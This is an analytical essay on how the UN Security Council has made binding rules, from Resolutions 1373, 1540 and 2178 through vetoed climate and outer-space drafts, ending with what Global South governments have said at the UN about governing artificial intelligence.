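The UN Secretary-General cited an estimate that by September 2014 more than 13,000 people from over 80 countries had joined Islamic State and the Nusra Front. On 3 September Samantha Power, the American ambassador to the UN, proposed in *Security Council summit on foreign terrorist fighters* (2014) that the Council adopt a resolution on the subject at a meeting chaired by President Obama. The United States sent the other members a draft on the evening of 8 September, according to a Reuters story carried by Business Recorder. Governments outside the Council could soon read it too, because a blog posted the text and *US Draft UN Security Council Resolution on Foreign Terrorist Fighters* (Poplin, 2014) linked to it on 10 September.

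Two rounds of talks followed. By 22 September the draft was "in blue", meaning in final form for a vote, and two days later the Council adopted it unanimously as Resolution 2178. It requires every state to make it a serious crime to travel abroad for terrorism, or to finance or organise such travel. States must also refuse entry to anyone if they have credible information that the person has such plans, though they need not turn away their own nationals or permanent residents. Like Resolution 1373, the resolution does not define terrorism.

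Members did get some wording changed. Security Council Report's *Security Council Summit Meeting and Resolution on Foreign Terrorist Fighters* (2014) describes the talks as generally smooth, and attributes a line on the abuse of refugee status to Russia and language on sovereignty to Chad and China. Both are in the preamble. Members also discussed human rights law, and the final text refers to it in paragraph 5, which is binding. Nobody settled how a traveller stopped at a border could challenge the information against them. Letta Tayler, whose 2016 article Wang cites, later wrote of "human rights rollbacks" under the resolution.

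Non-members had much less chance to influence the text than in 2004. The United States had planned a briefing in which only Council members would take part, and the Council turned it into an open debate because so many other states were interested. But the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution Condemning Violent Extremism* (2014) records that the leaders spoke after the vote. More than 50 speakers spoke over about four hours, too late to change the text. This did not meet Talmon's condition that states should be able to speak before the Council legislates.

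They could still co-sponsor it, though. The United Nations' *CTED Executive Director welcomes Security Council resolution on foreign terrorist fighters* (2014) reports 104 co-sponsors, compared with seven for Resolution 1540. The UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2014) lists Algeria as a sponsor, even though Algeria had denied in 2004 that the Charter let the Council legislate. Russia and South Africa are not listed, but Russia voted in favour.

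The UN's summary of the speeches contains no complaint about the Council making law. Argentina's president came closest to dissent, asking for a rethink of counter-terrorism strategy and more respect for human rights. Governments had given Resolution 1373 a similar welcome after almost no consultation. They seem to mind much less who writes the rule when it concerns terrorism, perhaps because most of them already want these powers at home. It is also awkward to raise a point about the Charter at a summit chaired by the American president.

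The Council can later make a soft rule binding, as it did with one in Resolution 2178. Paragraph 9 only called upon states to make airlines hand over passenger lists in advance. In December 2017, the Council made this a duty in Resolution 2396 and added duties to build systems for passenger booking records and biometric data. This case qualifies Wang's claim about restraint.

### Two reviews of Resolution 1540

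The 1540 Committee consulted more openly when it reviewed how Resolution 1540 was working. It invited all UN members, international organisations and outside groups to three days of open consultations in New York in June 2016 and another three from 31 May 2022. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2325 after the first round, in December 2016, and Resolution 2663 after the second, in November 2022.

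States at these meetings had years of experience that they had lacked in the debate of April 2004, so they could say which forms were useless or which requests for help had gone unanswered. But the stakes were also lower, because neither resolution added a duty on the scale of the original ones. Resolution 2325 mostly encouraged states to do what they already had to do, and Resolution 2663 mainly renewed the committee. States could speak freely about how the rule worked because whether to have it was no longer in question.

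Even so, Council members settled the wording themselves, months after outsiders had been consulted on the review. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) calls the negotiations difficult and reports that Mexico, which chaired the committee, circulated its first draft of Resolution 2663 on 14 November 2022. The Council voted sixteen days later, on the day the committee's mandate would have run out.

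In 2004 Mexico wanted states to negotiate such rules outside the Security Council and worried about the precedent, but in 2022 it helped renew the resolution's mandate by drafting the text.

### Climate and security: 113 co-sponsors and a veto

Germany prepared a Council resolution on climate change and security in July 2020, but dropped it when the Trump administration said it would block any such text (Security Council Report, 2022). Ireland and Niger took up a less ambitious version the next year. It would have asked the Secretary-General to make climate risks a central part of the UN's strategies for preventing conflict, but would not have required any state to pass a law.

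On 29 November 2021 the two sponsors put the draft under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a member objects by a deadline. China, India and Russia objected and sent the other members nearly identical letters. An open debate on 9 December drew nearly 60 speakers. The UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021) records that on 13 December twelve members voted for the draft, India and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. Russia's vote vetoed the draft. India has no veto, but its vote meant the sponsors could not argue that only a permanent member had opposed them.

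The draft had 113 co-sponsors, or 59 per cent of the UN's members. A UN press release also gives 131 in one place, but the official list has 113 names. This was then the second-highest total for any Council draft, according to Crisis Group, a research organisation that had recommended inviting co-sponsors. Only a 2014 resolution on Ebola had more, with 134.

Russia countered by asking about the 80 countries that had not signed. But not signing did not necessarily show opposition, since the 80 included France, Kenya and Viet Nam, which had just voted for the draft. A missing signature can mean opposition, indifference or a reservation about tactics.

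Kenya's reservation was about tactics. Its ambassador, Martin Kimani, told the Council that Kenya had not co-sponsored the draft because it saw a "profound risk" in adopting it without broad agreement. He thought some of the critics' arguments were important and that the sponsors could have included them. He also asked why some of the draft's strongest supporters had backed weaker climate commitments in Glasgow the month before.

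Accounts of the negotiations conflict. Ireland spoke of months of consultations, and Mexico said the sponsors had listened to a wide range of concerns, but Russia said they had refused to discuss the substance with anyone. Although Norway co-sponsored the draft, *Russia's 'nyet' does not mean climate security is off the Security Council*, a commentary from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, gives some support to Russia's version. It found that supporters and opponents had largely talked past each other, and that attempts to engage with the objectors' concerns were few and difficult.

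Further negotiation might not have saved the draft. Russia opposed any general link between climate change and security, partly because climate change affects every country, so the link could become a pretext for putting almost any country on the Council's agenda. Russia, China and India offered a different draft, about the Sahel alone. Ireland and Niger could have accepted it and got a useful resolution on one region, but they would have given up the general principle their own draft was meant to establish.

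### Outer space: five weeks of concessions

In February 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a space-based nuclear weapon to attack satellites, which Russia denied. On 14 March the United States and Japan circulated a draft resolution affirming the existing duty of parties to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty not to place weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

Security Council Report's *Vote on Draft Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction in Outer Space* (2024) gives an unusually full timeline:

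- The sponsors held two rounds of talks in person and many one-to-one discussions, and produced three revised drafts.
- They put a fourth version under silence from 9 to 11 April, and China and Russia objected.
- After more private talks, they put a slightly amended text in blue on 18 April.
- Russia filed an amendment the next day.
- The Council voted on 24 April, 41 days after the first draft.

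The sponsors conceded a good deal in that time. China and Russia wanted a ban on all weapons in space and early negotiations on a treaty. Paragraph 3 of the UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2024) partly met these demands by recognising the need for further measures, "including political commitments and legally binding instruments", and leaving the main role in negotiating them to the Conference on Disarmament. Switzerland told the UN Security Council's *9616th meeting* (2024) that the sponsors' flexibility and compromises had motivated its support, and Guyana praised the openness of the consultations.

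Thirteen members voted for the draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia argued that the ban had been in force for 57 years, so the only purpose of repeating it was to vilify Russia. It also complained, correctly, that the draft contained restrictions that no treaty had. The draft called on states not to *develop* such weapons for use in orbit, while the treaty only bans placing them there. But this provision was only a request, and President Putin had already said that Russia had no plans to put nuclear weapons in space.

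A permanent member was always likely to veto a draft that responded to an accusation against that member. China's objection to "interdict" in 2004 had been easier to resolve, because the United States could delete the word and keep the resolution.

The other members' positions are clearer from the vote on the amendment. Seven supported it: China, Russia, Algeria, Ecuador, Guyana, Mozambique and Sierra Leone. Seven opposed it and Switzerland abstained, so it fell two votes short. After five weeks of negotiation, the fifteen states had split exactly as they did in October 2023, when a General Assembly committee approved a resolution with an identical paragraph by 122 votes to 49.

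All five elected members from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean voted for the amendment, which would have broadened the text, and then for the unamended draft. None of them had co-sponsored the draft. Algeria explained that it saw the draft as a step towards a binding treaty on all weapons in space.

Russia then submitted its own draft, co-sponsored by Belarus, China, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria. On 20 May it got the same seven votes for and seven against. Malta's *Security Council adoption resolution on Outer Space, 20 May 2024* (2024) gives procedure as the main reason for Malta's vote against, because the text left out the views of many members. Russia thus lost support for much the same conduct it had accused others of. Malta also regretted that Russia had removed a reference to international law applying in space.

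### What a co-sponsor's signature is worth

Under the Council's rules, a non-member that takes part in a meeting may submit a draft, but the Council votes on it only if one of its own members asks. A non-member that co-sponsors a draft is therefore listed on the front page but has no vote. The figures for five drafts show that the number of co-sponsors had little to do with the result.

| Draft | Time before the full Council | Co-sponsors | For, against, abstaining | Result |
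|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 (2004) | 5 weeks | 7 | 15, 0, 0 | Adopted |
| Resolution 2178 (2014) | 16 days | 104 | 15, 0, 0 | Adopted |
| Climate and security (2021) | Several months | 113 | 12, 2, 1 | Vetoed by Russia |
| United States and Japan on outer space (2024) | 41 days | 65 | 13, 1, 1 | Vetoed by Russia |
| Russia on outer space (2024) | Under 4 weeks | 6 | 7, 7, 1 | Two votes short |

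The quickest of the five resolutions passed unanimously because the permanent members agreed on the subject before anyone wrote a draft, so the time each took does not explain the results either.

A sponsor can still learn something from which states co-sponsor a draft. Of the ten non-members that had objected to the Council's method in 2004, three (Mexico, Namibia and Nigeria) co-sponsored the climate draft. Many of the 113 co-sponsors were small island and African states that live with droughts or rising seas and wanted the Council to take up the subject. This suggests that a state's view of the Council's role depends partly on whether it expects to gain from the decision, although the climate draft was also easier to sign because it imposed no duties on states.

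But co-sponsoring a resolution is a poor substitute for helping to draft it. The United States and Japan opened their outer space draft to the wider membership only after they had put it in blue. Of the 65 co-sponsors, 59 were outside the Council, and those states could only accept or leave a finished text. With Resolution 1540, non-members had few ways to show support, but some saw unofficial copies while the permanent members were still drafting, and elected members took up some of their concerns. If a sponsor wants governments to feel that a rule is partly theirs, the older method seems better, even though it doesn't produce a long list of co-sponsors.

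A long list can at least make a veto more embarrassing. Since April 2022 the General Assembly has had a standing rule to debate every veto, and in May 2024 it debated Russia's veto of the draft on outer space (UN Geneva, 2024). Russia had to face the whole membership, but the debate did not revive the draft.

### The claim that the subject belongs elsewhere

In both failed cases the objectors said that the Council was the wrong place for the subject. India made the most careful version of this argument in 2021. Its ambassador, T. S. Tirumurti, told the Council that nearly all states had spent three decades negotiating climate rules by consensus under the UN's climate convention. He said those rules balanced emission cuts against money and technology for poorer countries. He saw no practical need for a Council resolution except to move decisions to a body where most developing countries have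 no part in them. He also said that several Council members were among the largest historical emitters. China feared that the draft would give rich countries new excuses to avoid their commitments.

Niger gave a good reply, pointing out that the Council had adopted resolutions on the COVID-19 pandemic even though the World Health Organization exists. Ireland said the draft covered only climate risks in conflicts already on the Council's agenda and did not set up a rival to the convention. India was worried less about the text than about what it might lead to, and sponsors find it hard to address that fear with an amendment.

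On outer space, China preferred the Conference on Disarmament, the UN committee on the peaceful uses of outer space, and the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, where it said all states could take part "on an equal footing". Russia accused the Council of trying to impose its members' opinion on everyone else.

This argument was less convincing than India's case. The Conference on Disarmament last had a committee on an arms race in space in 1994, so sending the subject there meant in practice that it would make no progress soon. Four weeks later, Russia also asked the Council to adopt its own draft on the subject. Japan and Britain were not consistent either. They wanted the Council to pronounce on weapons of mass destruction in space but opposed the Russian amendment, arguing partly that the wider debate belonged in other bodies.

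A government can use the forum argument as a tactic even though others sincerely believe it. Viet Nam voted for the climate draft but called the climate convention the primary forum for negotiating climate action. Algeria voted for the outer space draft but wanted the Conference on Disarmament to negotiate a treaty. A clause that defers to such a body may be enough for states like these. The outer space draft had one, and so did the climate draft, which according to Mexico recognised the central role of the climate convention. The clauses did not satisfy Russia, which had other reasons to oppose the drafts.

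### A statement on terrorism, September 2026

Terrorism has been the easiest subject for Council lawmaking, but technology has made agreement harder even on that subject. On 11 September 2026 the Council met to mark 25 years since the attacks on the United States. Members were due to adopt a presidential statement, their first on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over naming particular groups and new wording on technology. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), which carried the UN's news report, said the briefers would focus on militants' use of artificial intelligence, drones and encrypted platforms.

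A presidential statement creates no duties, and the Council issues one only if all fifteen members agree. A single elected member can therefore block a statement but not a resolution. The report does not say which members objected to the technology wording or what they wanted instead. In 2014 the Council had taken only sixteen days to agree to require new criminal laws in every country.

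## Whether consultation and concessions won acceptance

States reported much more slowly on Resolution 1540 than on Resolution 1373, even though the sponsors of 1540 consulted widely and the United States had consulted almost nobody on 1373 in 2001. The Non-Aligned Movement still denies that the Council had the power to legislate. But 185 of the 193 UN members have now reported to the 1540 Committee, and most of the latecomers seem to have lacked staff or interest rather than opposed the resolution on principle. Nobody knows how they would have behaved without the consultation.

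### What non-aligned states have said since 2004

Some of the states that objected in April 2004 softened within months. That autumn, the General Assembly adopted without a vote a text on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, which mentioned Resolution 1540 in its preamble. Its ten sponsors, listed by Datan, included India and Nepal, both of which had objected in April to the Council making such rules. They were willing to build on the resolution but had not conceded that the Council had the authority to make it, since a preamble can mention a resolution without endorsing how the Council made it.

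*A Quest for Legitimacy* (Ahrnens, 2007), a doctoral thesis on how states argued about the two resolutions, follows the objection through the next two years of Council debates. In 2005 Pakistan and Syria insisted that the 1540 Committee should supplement treaties, not replace them. In February 2006 Brazil complained of "legislative activity that concerns us all" and was unenthusiastic about extending the committee's term. Indonesia, another objector, was willing to accept an extension as long as the committee's mandate stayed the same.

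After a regional seminar in Buenos Aires in September 2005, France told the Council that states had once felt the Council was legislating in their place but now understood the resolution's aims better. France had co-sponsored the resolution, so it had an interest in seeing progress.

The Non-Aligned Movement's common position does not show any shift in attitudes. Its *Final Document* (2024), agreed at a summit in Kampala, states as "a principled position" that the Council "does not have legislative power on the subject of the resolution". The movement's leaders warned against the Council's "continuing practice" of defining what laws states must pass, and wanted the General Assembly to deal with the matter. Yet they support much of what Resolution 1540 requires, and urged every state to strengthen its national measures to stop terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

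The leaders also asked for reviews of Resolution 1540 to proceed by consensus and through open consultations with all member states. They evidently value consultation but don't accept it as a substitute for authority.

The summit's wording may be a poor guide to how strongly governments feel today. The document lists six Council resolutions on the subject, ending with one from December 2016, and leaves out Resolution 2663 of November 2022. Somebody probably copied the paragraph from an older text. Deleting it would take the agreement of some 120 governments, and keeping it does them no harm, so a few committed objectors can preserve a position that most of the others have stopped thinking about. Uganda repeated the warning about legislative requirements to the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025, in the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by Delegation of the Republic of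 Uganda* (2025).

Individual members of the movement meanwhile work with the 1540 Committee. Mozambique joined it in hosting a training course for African officials in November 2024, and Panama agreed to do the same for Latin America and the Caribbean in December 2025. The committee reported visits to four states over the preceding year, all at the governments' invitation, to help with their action plans. According to the United Nations, 20 states updated the contact details of their officials responsible for the resolution during 2025. These are small acts, but a government that considered the whole arrangement illegitimate would have little reason to take them.

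### How quickly states reported

In both resolutions, the Security Council told states to report to a new committee, so the dates of first reports allow a rough comparison. Ahlström's 2007 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, gives most of the figures. Ahrnens gives the date when the last state reported under Resolution 1373, and Datan gives the count for spring 2005.

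| | Resolution 1373 | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for a first report | 90 days | 6 months |
| Reports at or just after the deadline | 112 of 189 members (59%) | 59 of 191 members (31%) |
| Time taken to reach 112 reports | About 3 months | About 12 months |
| Reports after nearly 20 months | All 191 members | 124 of 191 members (65%) |

São Tomé and Príncipe was the last state to report under Resolution 1373, on 22 May 2003. Under Resolution 1540, 129 states had reported by April 2006, two years after its adoption, and only three more had done so by that September. Reporting did not become nearly universal until the 2020s, and eight states had still not reported in October 2025. The committee's chair had written to them again the month before, but did not name them in public.

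Even after the sponsors conceded a doubling of the time for first reports, from 90 days to six months, fewer than a third of states met the deadline. But governments could not use all of that time well. The 1540 Committee began work in June 2004 and adopted guidelines for the reports only in August, so a ministry that waited for them had less than three months. The committee's first experts started in February 2005, after the deadline had passed.

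Observers disagreed about whether the reports showed acceptance. Datan took the 112 reports submitted in the first year as a sign of general international support. Ahlström, writing after more had come in, thought acceptance was "still far from universal". Nobody had said beforehand how many reports would count as success. Ahlström also cautioned that a state might fail to report for practical as well as political reasons, especially as the resolution set no penalty.

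The states that had reported by 2006 accounted for the overwhelming majority of trade in the relevant goods and technologies. If the aim was to control the main suppliers, the Council was doing better than the number of reports suggests. But it had bound every state because smugglers can use countries that make nothing sensitive themselves, and many of the states that had not reported were such countries.

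### What else was different

The attacks of September 2001 gave governments a motive to respond quickly that they did not have in April 2004. Ahrnens thinks governments readily consented to Resolution 1373 partly because of the agitated mood after the attacks and the expectation that a Council resolution would work. Their consent to Resolution 1540 was more conditional.

Resolution 1373 also drew on the 1999 treaty against terrorist financing, which the General Assembly had adopted without a vote, so governments had already had a chance to negotiate much of the resolution's content. Resolution 1540 had no comparable text to draw on. Datan argues that Resolution 1373 therefore had a political legitimacy that Resolution 1540 lacked, and that Resolution 1540 also required more of states.

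If Datan is right, the fast response to Resolution 1373 is poor evidence that consultation doesn't matter. States may have accepted the rules partly because they had helped to write them two years earlier, in a body where they all had a vote. But hardly any had joined the treaty by September 2001, so most had not yet shown they were ready to carry it out.

The subject was harder too. In December 2004 the 1540 Committee's chair, the Romanian ambassador Mihnea Motoc, told the Council that its work involved added complexity and sensitivity. A finance ministry can describe its rules on freezing bank accounts fairly easily, whereas a report on Resolution 1540 needs information from several ministries. Pakistan pointed out that some developed countries were also late, so poverty explained only some of the late reports.

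By 2004 many governments were also tired of writing reports. Once every state had submitted its first report under Resolution 1373, the counter-terrorism committee sent follow-up questions, and the replies began to slip. Ahrnens gives the number of states that were late:

- July 2003: 36
- October 2003: 48
- June 2004: 71
- September 2004: 78

The last figure, 41 per cent of the UN's members, comes from the month before first reports under Resolution 1540 were due. So the same governments were falling behind on a resolution they had welcomed. A later chair of the counter-terrorism committee, the Danish ambassador Ellen Margrethe Løj, spoke of "seemingly endless reporting" and admitted that states which sent information seemed only to get requests for more. African members of the UN said that they had other priorities and that late reports did not mean indifference. Resolution 1540 would probably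 have started slowly in 2004 however the Council had adopted it.

Comparing the two is also difficult because sponsors consult more when they expect resistance. The United States could skip consultation in September 2001 because hardly anyone was going to object, while the sponsors in 2004 had good reason to expect resistance. Consultation would therefore be associated with a worse reception even if it helped.

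The comparison cannot isolate the effect of consultation, but it shows that a resolution can get a rapid and universal first response without consultation on its text, and that five weeks of consultation do not guarantee one.

### The laws behind the reports

A government can report promptly without changing anything. The 1540 Committee's April 2006 review, which Ahlström summarises, counted the measures that states said they had in place. The percentages below are of all 191 UN members at the time. They are minimums, because a state that had not reported might still have had the measures.

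| Measure | States | Share of UN members |
|---|---|---|
| Some export controls on items related to these weapons | 80 | 42% |
| A legal framework for controlling goods at the border | 77 | 40% |
| Penalties in export control law | 69 | 36% |
| Checks on how a buyer will use the goods | 49 | 26% |
| A ban on non-State actors acquiring means of delivery | 36 | 19% |
| Controls on financing such exports | 16 | 8% |
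| Accounting for and securing means of delivery | 14 | 7% |
| Controls on transport services for such exports | 9 | 5% |

Even these numbers overstate what the resolution had achieved in two years. Many states listed laws they had passed earlier to carry out the weapons treaties, and the committee objected that those treaties mostly concern the conduct of states rather than private people. Others counted rules on workplace safety or the environment. Only some governments had shown interest in reviewing their existing laws. Export controls were most complete in countries that already took part in the informal export-control groups, so those controls had little to do with the resolution or the way the Council adopted it.

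States did best on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention already obliged its members to pass domestic laws, and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had spent several years pressing and helping them to do so. Because the same governments had gone through the same Council process for all three kinds of weapon, that process cannot explain the difference, which probably came from the treaty duty and an agency with staff to follow it up. Ten years later, the committee still recorded fewer than half of the possible measures as in place across the whole resolution.

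#### Unwilling or unable

In April 2006, 62 states had not sent a first report. More than half were in Africa (at least 32 of the continent's 53 UN members at the time), and another large group were small Pacific states. Most had joined the weapons treaties but were outside the export-control groups.

The pattern of missing reports fits a shortage of officials much better than a boycott. In the April 2004 debate, ten non-members objected to the Council making the rules, and only four of them (Egypt, Namibia, Nigeria and South Africa) are African. Even if all ten had refused to report, they would account for less than a sixth of the missing states, though other governments may have shared the objection without speaking.

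The committee's explanation, which Ahrnens quotes, was that states had too little understanding of the resolution, too little capacity or different priorities. Many governments thought the duties applied only to countries that possessed weapons of mass destruction. Despite months of briefings, a widely reported debate and a set of guidelines, those governments did not know that the resolution applied to them. Delegates in New York may have known this while officials at home did not.

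The committee's list should not settle the matter, though, because the committee depends on governments' cooperation and was unlikely to accuse dozens of them of defiance. "Different priorities" could also politely describe a government that is neither quite unwilling nor quite unable, but considers the resolution someone else's concern.

The Council was lenient with states that had missed the reporting deadline. In Resolution 1673 of April 2006, it called on them to report "without delay" but set no new deadline, and it addressed its binding decisions to the committee rather than to those states. Ahlström found it odd that the Council had to repeat a resolution that was already binding, and concluded that only a direct survey of compliance and the reasons for non-compliance could show whether the resolution had worked.

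The next comprehensive review, due before December 2027, would be a chance to do such a survey. The committee's experts were to start updating their record of every state's measures in 2026, and many Council members stressed these preparations at a briefing that March, according to UNODA's *1540 in Focus* (2026). The record lists which laws a state has. If the experts also asked ministries why any laws are missing, the answers would help more than another count of reports to distinguish states that are reluctant from those that lack the means.

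### Fair procedure or good results

Ahrnens studied what made states treat the two resolutions as legitimate. She read the Council debates, interviewed people in New York and Washington, and sorted the arguments into four kinds. Two were legal, about whether the Council had acted within its powers and whether the rules were clear and consistent. The other two were political, about whether states had consented and whether the rules would work.

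For both resolutions, supporters relied mainly on the political arguments and critics on the legal ones. Ahrnens concludes that in 2004 the sponsors deliberately used a more inclusive process to make up for doubts about the Council's powers. She found that the chance to take part and the changes that followed mattered more to states' consent than sympathy or a sense of emergency. This is the best support in the research for the sponsors' methods. But she also found that states did not see the process as equal to an ordinary treaty negotiation, and that their worries about the Council's powers faded little afterwards.

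Some governments cared more about results. The Philippines, which had argued for the open debate, said on the day of the vote that the threat should override "any legal niceties". Disappointing results then weakened effectiveness as an argument for the resolution. Britain, which had praised the Council's speed, complained in December 2004 that the response so far "does not do us much credit".

Speeches are limited evidence of motives, because diplomats choose arguments that sound respectable. A government that dislikes the cost of export controls may prefer to talk about the Charter. The debates also don't show whether states comply with a rule because they accept it or accept it because it seems to be working. With Resolution 1373, Ahrnens saw consent and confidence in the committee's work decline together and could not say which caused the other.

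Binder and Heupel found a legitimacy deficit over a period that includes the years of both resolutions, but they measured what states said about the Council in general. A government's opinion of the Council does not determine whether it passes an export control law. Survey experiments can separate the effect of procedure from that of results by giving randomly chosen people different accounts of the same decision. But their subjects are usually ordinary citizens, while officials and legislators decide whether to carry out Resolution 1540.

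The history of Resolution 1540 only modestly supports Asada's view that legitimacy keeps a rule effective. The number of first reports rose from 129 to 185 while the Non-Aligned Movement kept denying the Council's authority, so the dispute over legitimacy did not prevent states from complying with the modest request to report. It may have made them slower to comply with the expensive requests, but the available figures cannot show that.

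### Whether the Council has stopped legislating

Governments could also have responded to Resolution 1540 by making sure that few similar resolutions followed. Wang attributes the Council's restraint over the past decade both to the lesson of Resolution 1540 and to changes in international politics that have made any expansion of its legislative powers impossible. The dates fit the political explanation better. Members who had learned in 2004 to avoid legislative resolutions would hardly have adopted the counter-terrorism resolutions of 2014 and 2017 unanimously. The vetoes of 2021 and 2024 came as relations among the permanent members worsened, although neither draft would have created new duties for states.

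The idea that the Council learned a lesson from Resolution 1540 predates Wang's article. In 2007 Ahrnens suggested that persistent concern for states' equal part in making law might be one reason why the Council had not legislated again. But only three years had passed since the resolution, and the Council had legislated so rarely before that a gap of that length meant little. Ahlström thought the poor rate of reporting had probably taught at least some Council members a different lesson, that a binding resolution was not the "quick fix" they had expected.

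If members held back from more lawmaking because they concluded that binding rules achieve little in countries without the staff to apply them, a sponsor could offer money and experts. If they held back because of the resentment, that reflects badly on the methods of 2004, since the sponsors consulted more widely than was usual for a Council resolution and still made a repeat less attractive. In either case, terrorism seems to be the exception to this reluctance.

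## What governments of the Global South say about AI rules

Most governments of the Global South that have spoken at length about artificial intelligence at the UN want some international rules and want to help write them. They disagree about how far the rules should restrict the technology and whether the Security Council should be involved. Nearly all the evidence comes from speeches about AI in general, so it is a better guide to what governments want and fear than to how they would receive a binding text.

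### Who could speak

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It has discussed AI at least four times since.

| Date | Subject | Format | Could non-members speak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | AI and international peace and security | Open debate | Yes |
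| 23 September 2026 | Frontier AI and international security | Briefing | No |
| Late October 2026 | Emerging technologies and maritime security | Open debate | Yes |
| 24 November 2026 | Resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change | Open debate | Yes |

The 2026 briefing came closest to the subject of a possible binding resolution. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which convened it, argued that the subject falls within the Council's remit because AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

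The format of the UN meeting on frontier AI left most governments out. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Security Council members, experts and company executives took part. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the meeting, while India, Nigeria and South Africa, which were not on the Council, had no chance to reply.

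Those three governments could speak in the General Assembly's general debate that month, where every member may raise any subject. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches, compared with five speeches four years earlier. But leaders who also have to cover wars, debt and the climate seldom explain which UN body should write a rule.

Neither the Center on International Cooperation nor the UN News report on the November debate mentions any Council resolution on AI. Four of the Council's fifteen members issued a joint statement on 31 December 2025. Slovenia initiated it and Denmark, France and Greece supported it, so it had no signatory from the Global South. The Stimson Center, an American research organisation, notes that the statement took no position on how to govern AI, and attributes its careful wording to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should play any role.

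### A part in writing the rules

The most common demand is a share in making the rules. In September 2026 Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the General Assembly that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects both statements.

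DR Congo made the same demand inside the Council, where it holds a seat until the end of 2027. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the September briefing that developing countries should not simply receive norms they had too little part in creating. She also said they could not be reduced to users of technology designed elsewhere, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

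It is unclear from these speeches how large a role in making the rules would satisfy these governments. Mottley's "opportunity" could mean a hearing before the vote, like the one in April 2004, or a treaty conference in which each state has a vote and can refuse to join. The Maldives was a little more specific in 2025, when it asked for small island states to have a seat at the table and warned that otherwise the rules "will not reflect our realities". This argument is about practicality as well as status, much like the one the Philippines made before the vote on Resolution 1540.

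Some governments worry about companies as much as about powerful states. In the 2025 debate, Sierra Leone wanted a global framework to limit the harm from a few countries and private companies holding so much power, according to the United Nations' press summary, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*. Panama said that private development of AI could not continue to escape public scrutiny. A year later Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel on AI, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). These governments may see inviting chief executives to brief the Council as a poor substitute for inviting other states.

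### Access to computing, skills and technology

Developing countries also want the technology itself. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked the General Assembly for technology transfer, training and affordable access, so that the digital divide would not become an AI divide. DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, made a similar appeal and backed a proposed fund for building AI capacity. She also linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt, of which her country is the largest producer. South Africa also mentioned Africa's minerals and wanted more of them processed on the continent. Minerals give these two governments leverage that most developing states lack.

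Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, gave figures for the gap in the 2025 debate:

- The internet reaches 38 per cent of Africa, against a world average above 68 per cent.
- Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data.
- Only 10 of the African Union's 55 members have adopted the necessary laws on information technology.

If the Council required every state to pass laws on AI, about 45 African governments would have to write them in addition to more basic laws they still lack. They would face the same shortage of officials and legal drafters that hindered Resolution 1540.

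The Maldives made the most specific requests. It asked for a global scheme through which small island states could get computing power, safe models and cheap loans for AI projects, and in the same speech it called for independent audits of high-risk systems. It has good reason to want both more access and stricter safety rules, since it hopes to use AI for medical diagnosis, teaching and policing its waters but has few specialists to check whether a system works.

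### Fears about restrictions

Other governments fear that rules made in the name of safety would keep them from catching up. Pakistan, a Council member until the end of 2026, raised this concern at the September briefing. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said that Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI development, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He did not want a few countries or companies to control who gets the technology. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that Dar also backed a Chinese-led initiative for cooperation on AI.

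Dar objects to the unequal effects of a slowdown. A rule that stopped everyone at the present level would keep today's leaders ahead, and Pakistan would have promised not to overtake them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar structure, and Pakistan never joined it.

India has a broader objection. In 2025 it told the Council that states should avoid stigmatising technologies and must not restrict access to them for development. The following September its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the General Assembly that each nation has a right to shape its own AI ecosystem, including its models and how it uses them. India made much the same complaint about export controls in 2004.

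Nigeria objected to the mood of the discussion. Speaking for President Bola Tinubu, Vice-President Kashim Shettima said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that AI could be used to wage war, but also described its value for health care, schools, farming and government. A sponsor who opened with the risk of losing control of AI would probably find it hard to win Nigeria's support.

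Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further than any of them, promising not to regulate AI pre-emptively and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents. Argentina and India might both resist a binding resolution, but for nearly opposite reasons. Jaishankar was defending the right of governments to direct AI within their borders, whereas Milei thinks governments should mostly leave it alone. A clause protecting national control would therefore reassure India but do little to win Argentina's consent.

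### Governments that want binding rules

Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked the General Assembly in September 2026 for a UN convention on AI and said it was long overdue. Türkiye belongs to NATO and is not typical of the Global South, but a convention would meet a common demand there for rules that all states negotiate together. However, the states with the most advanced AI could decline to join.

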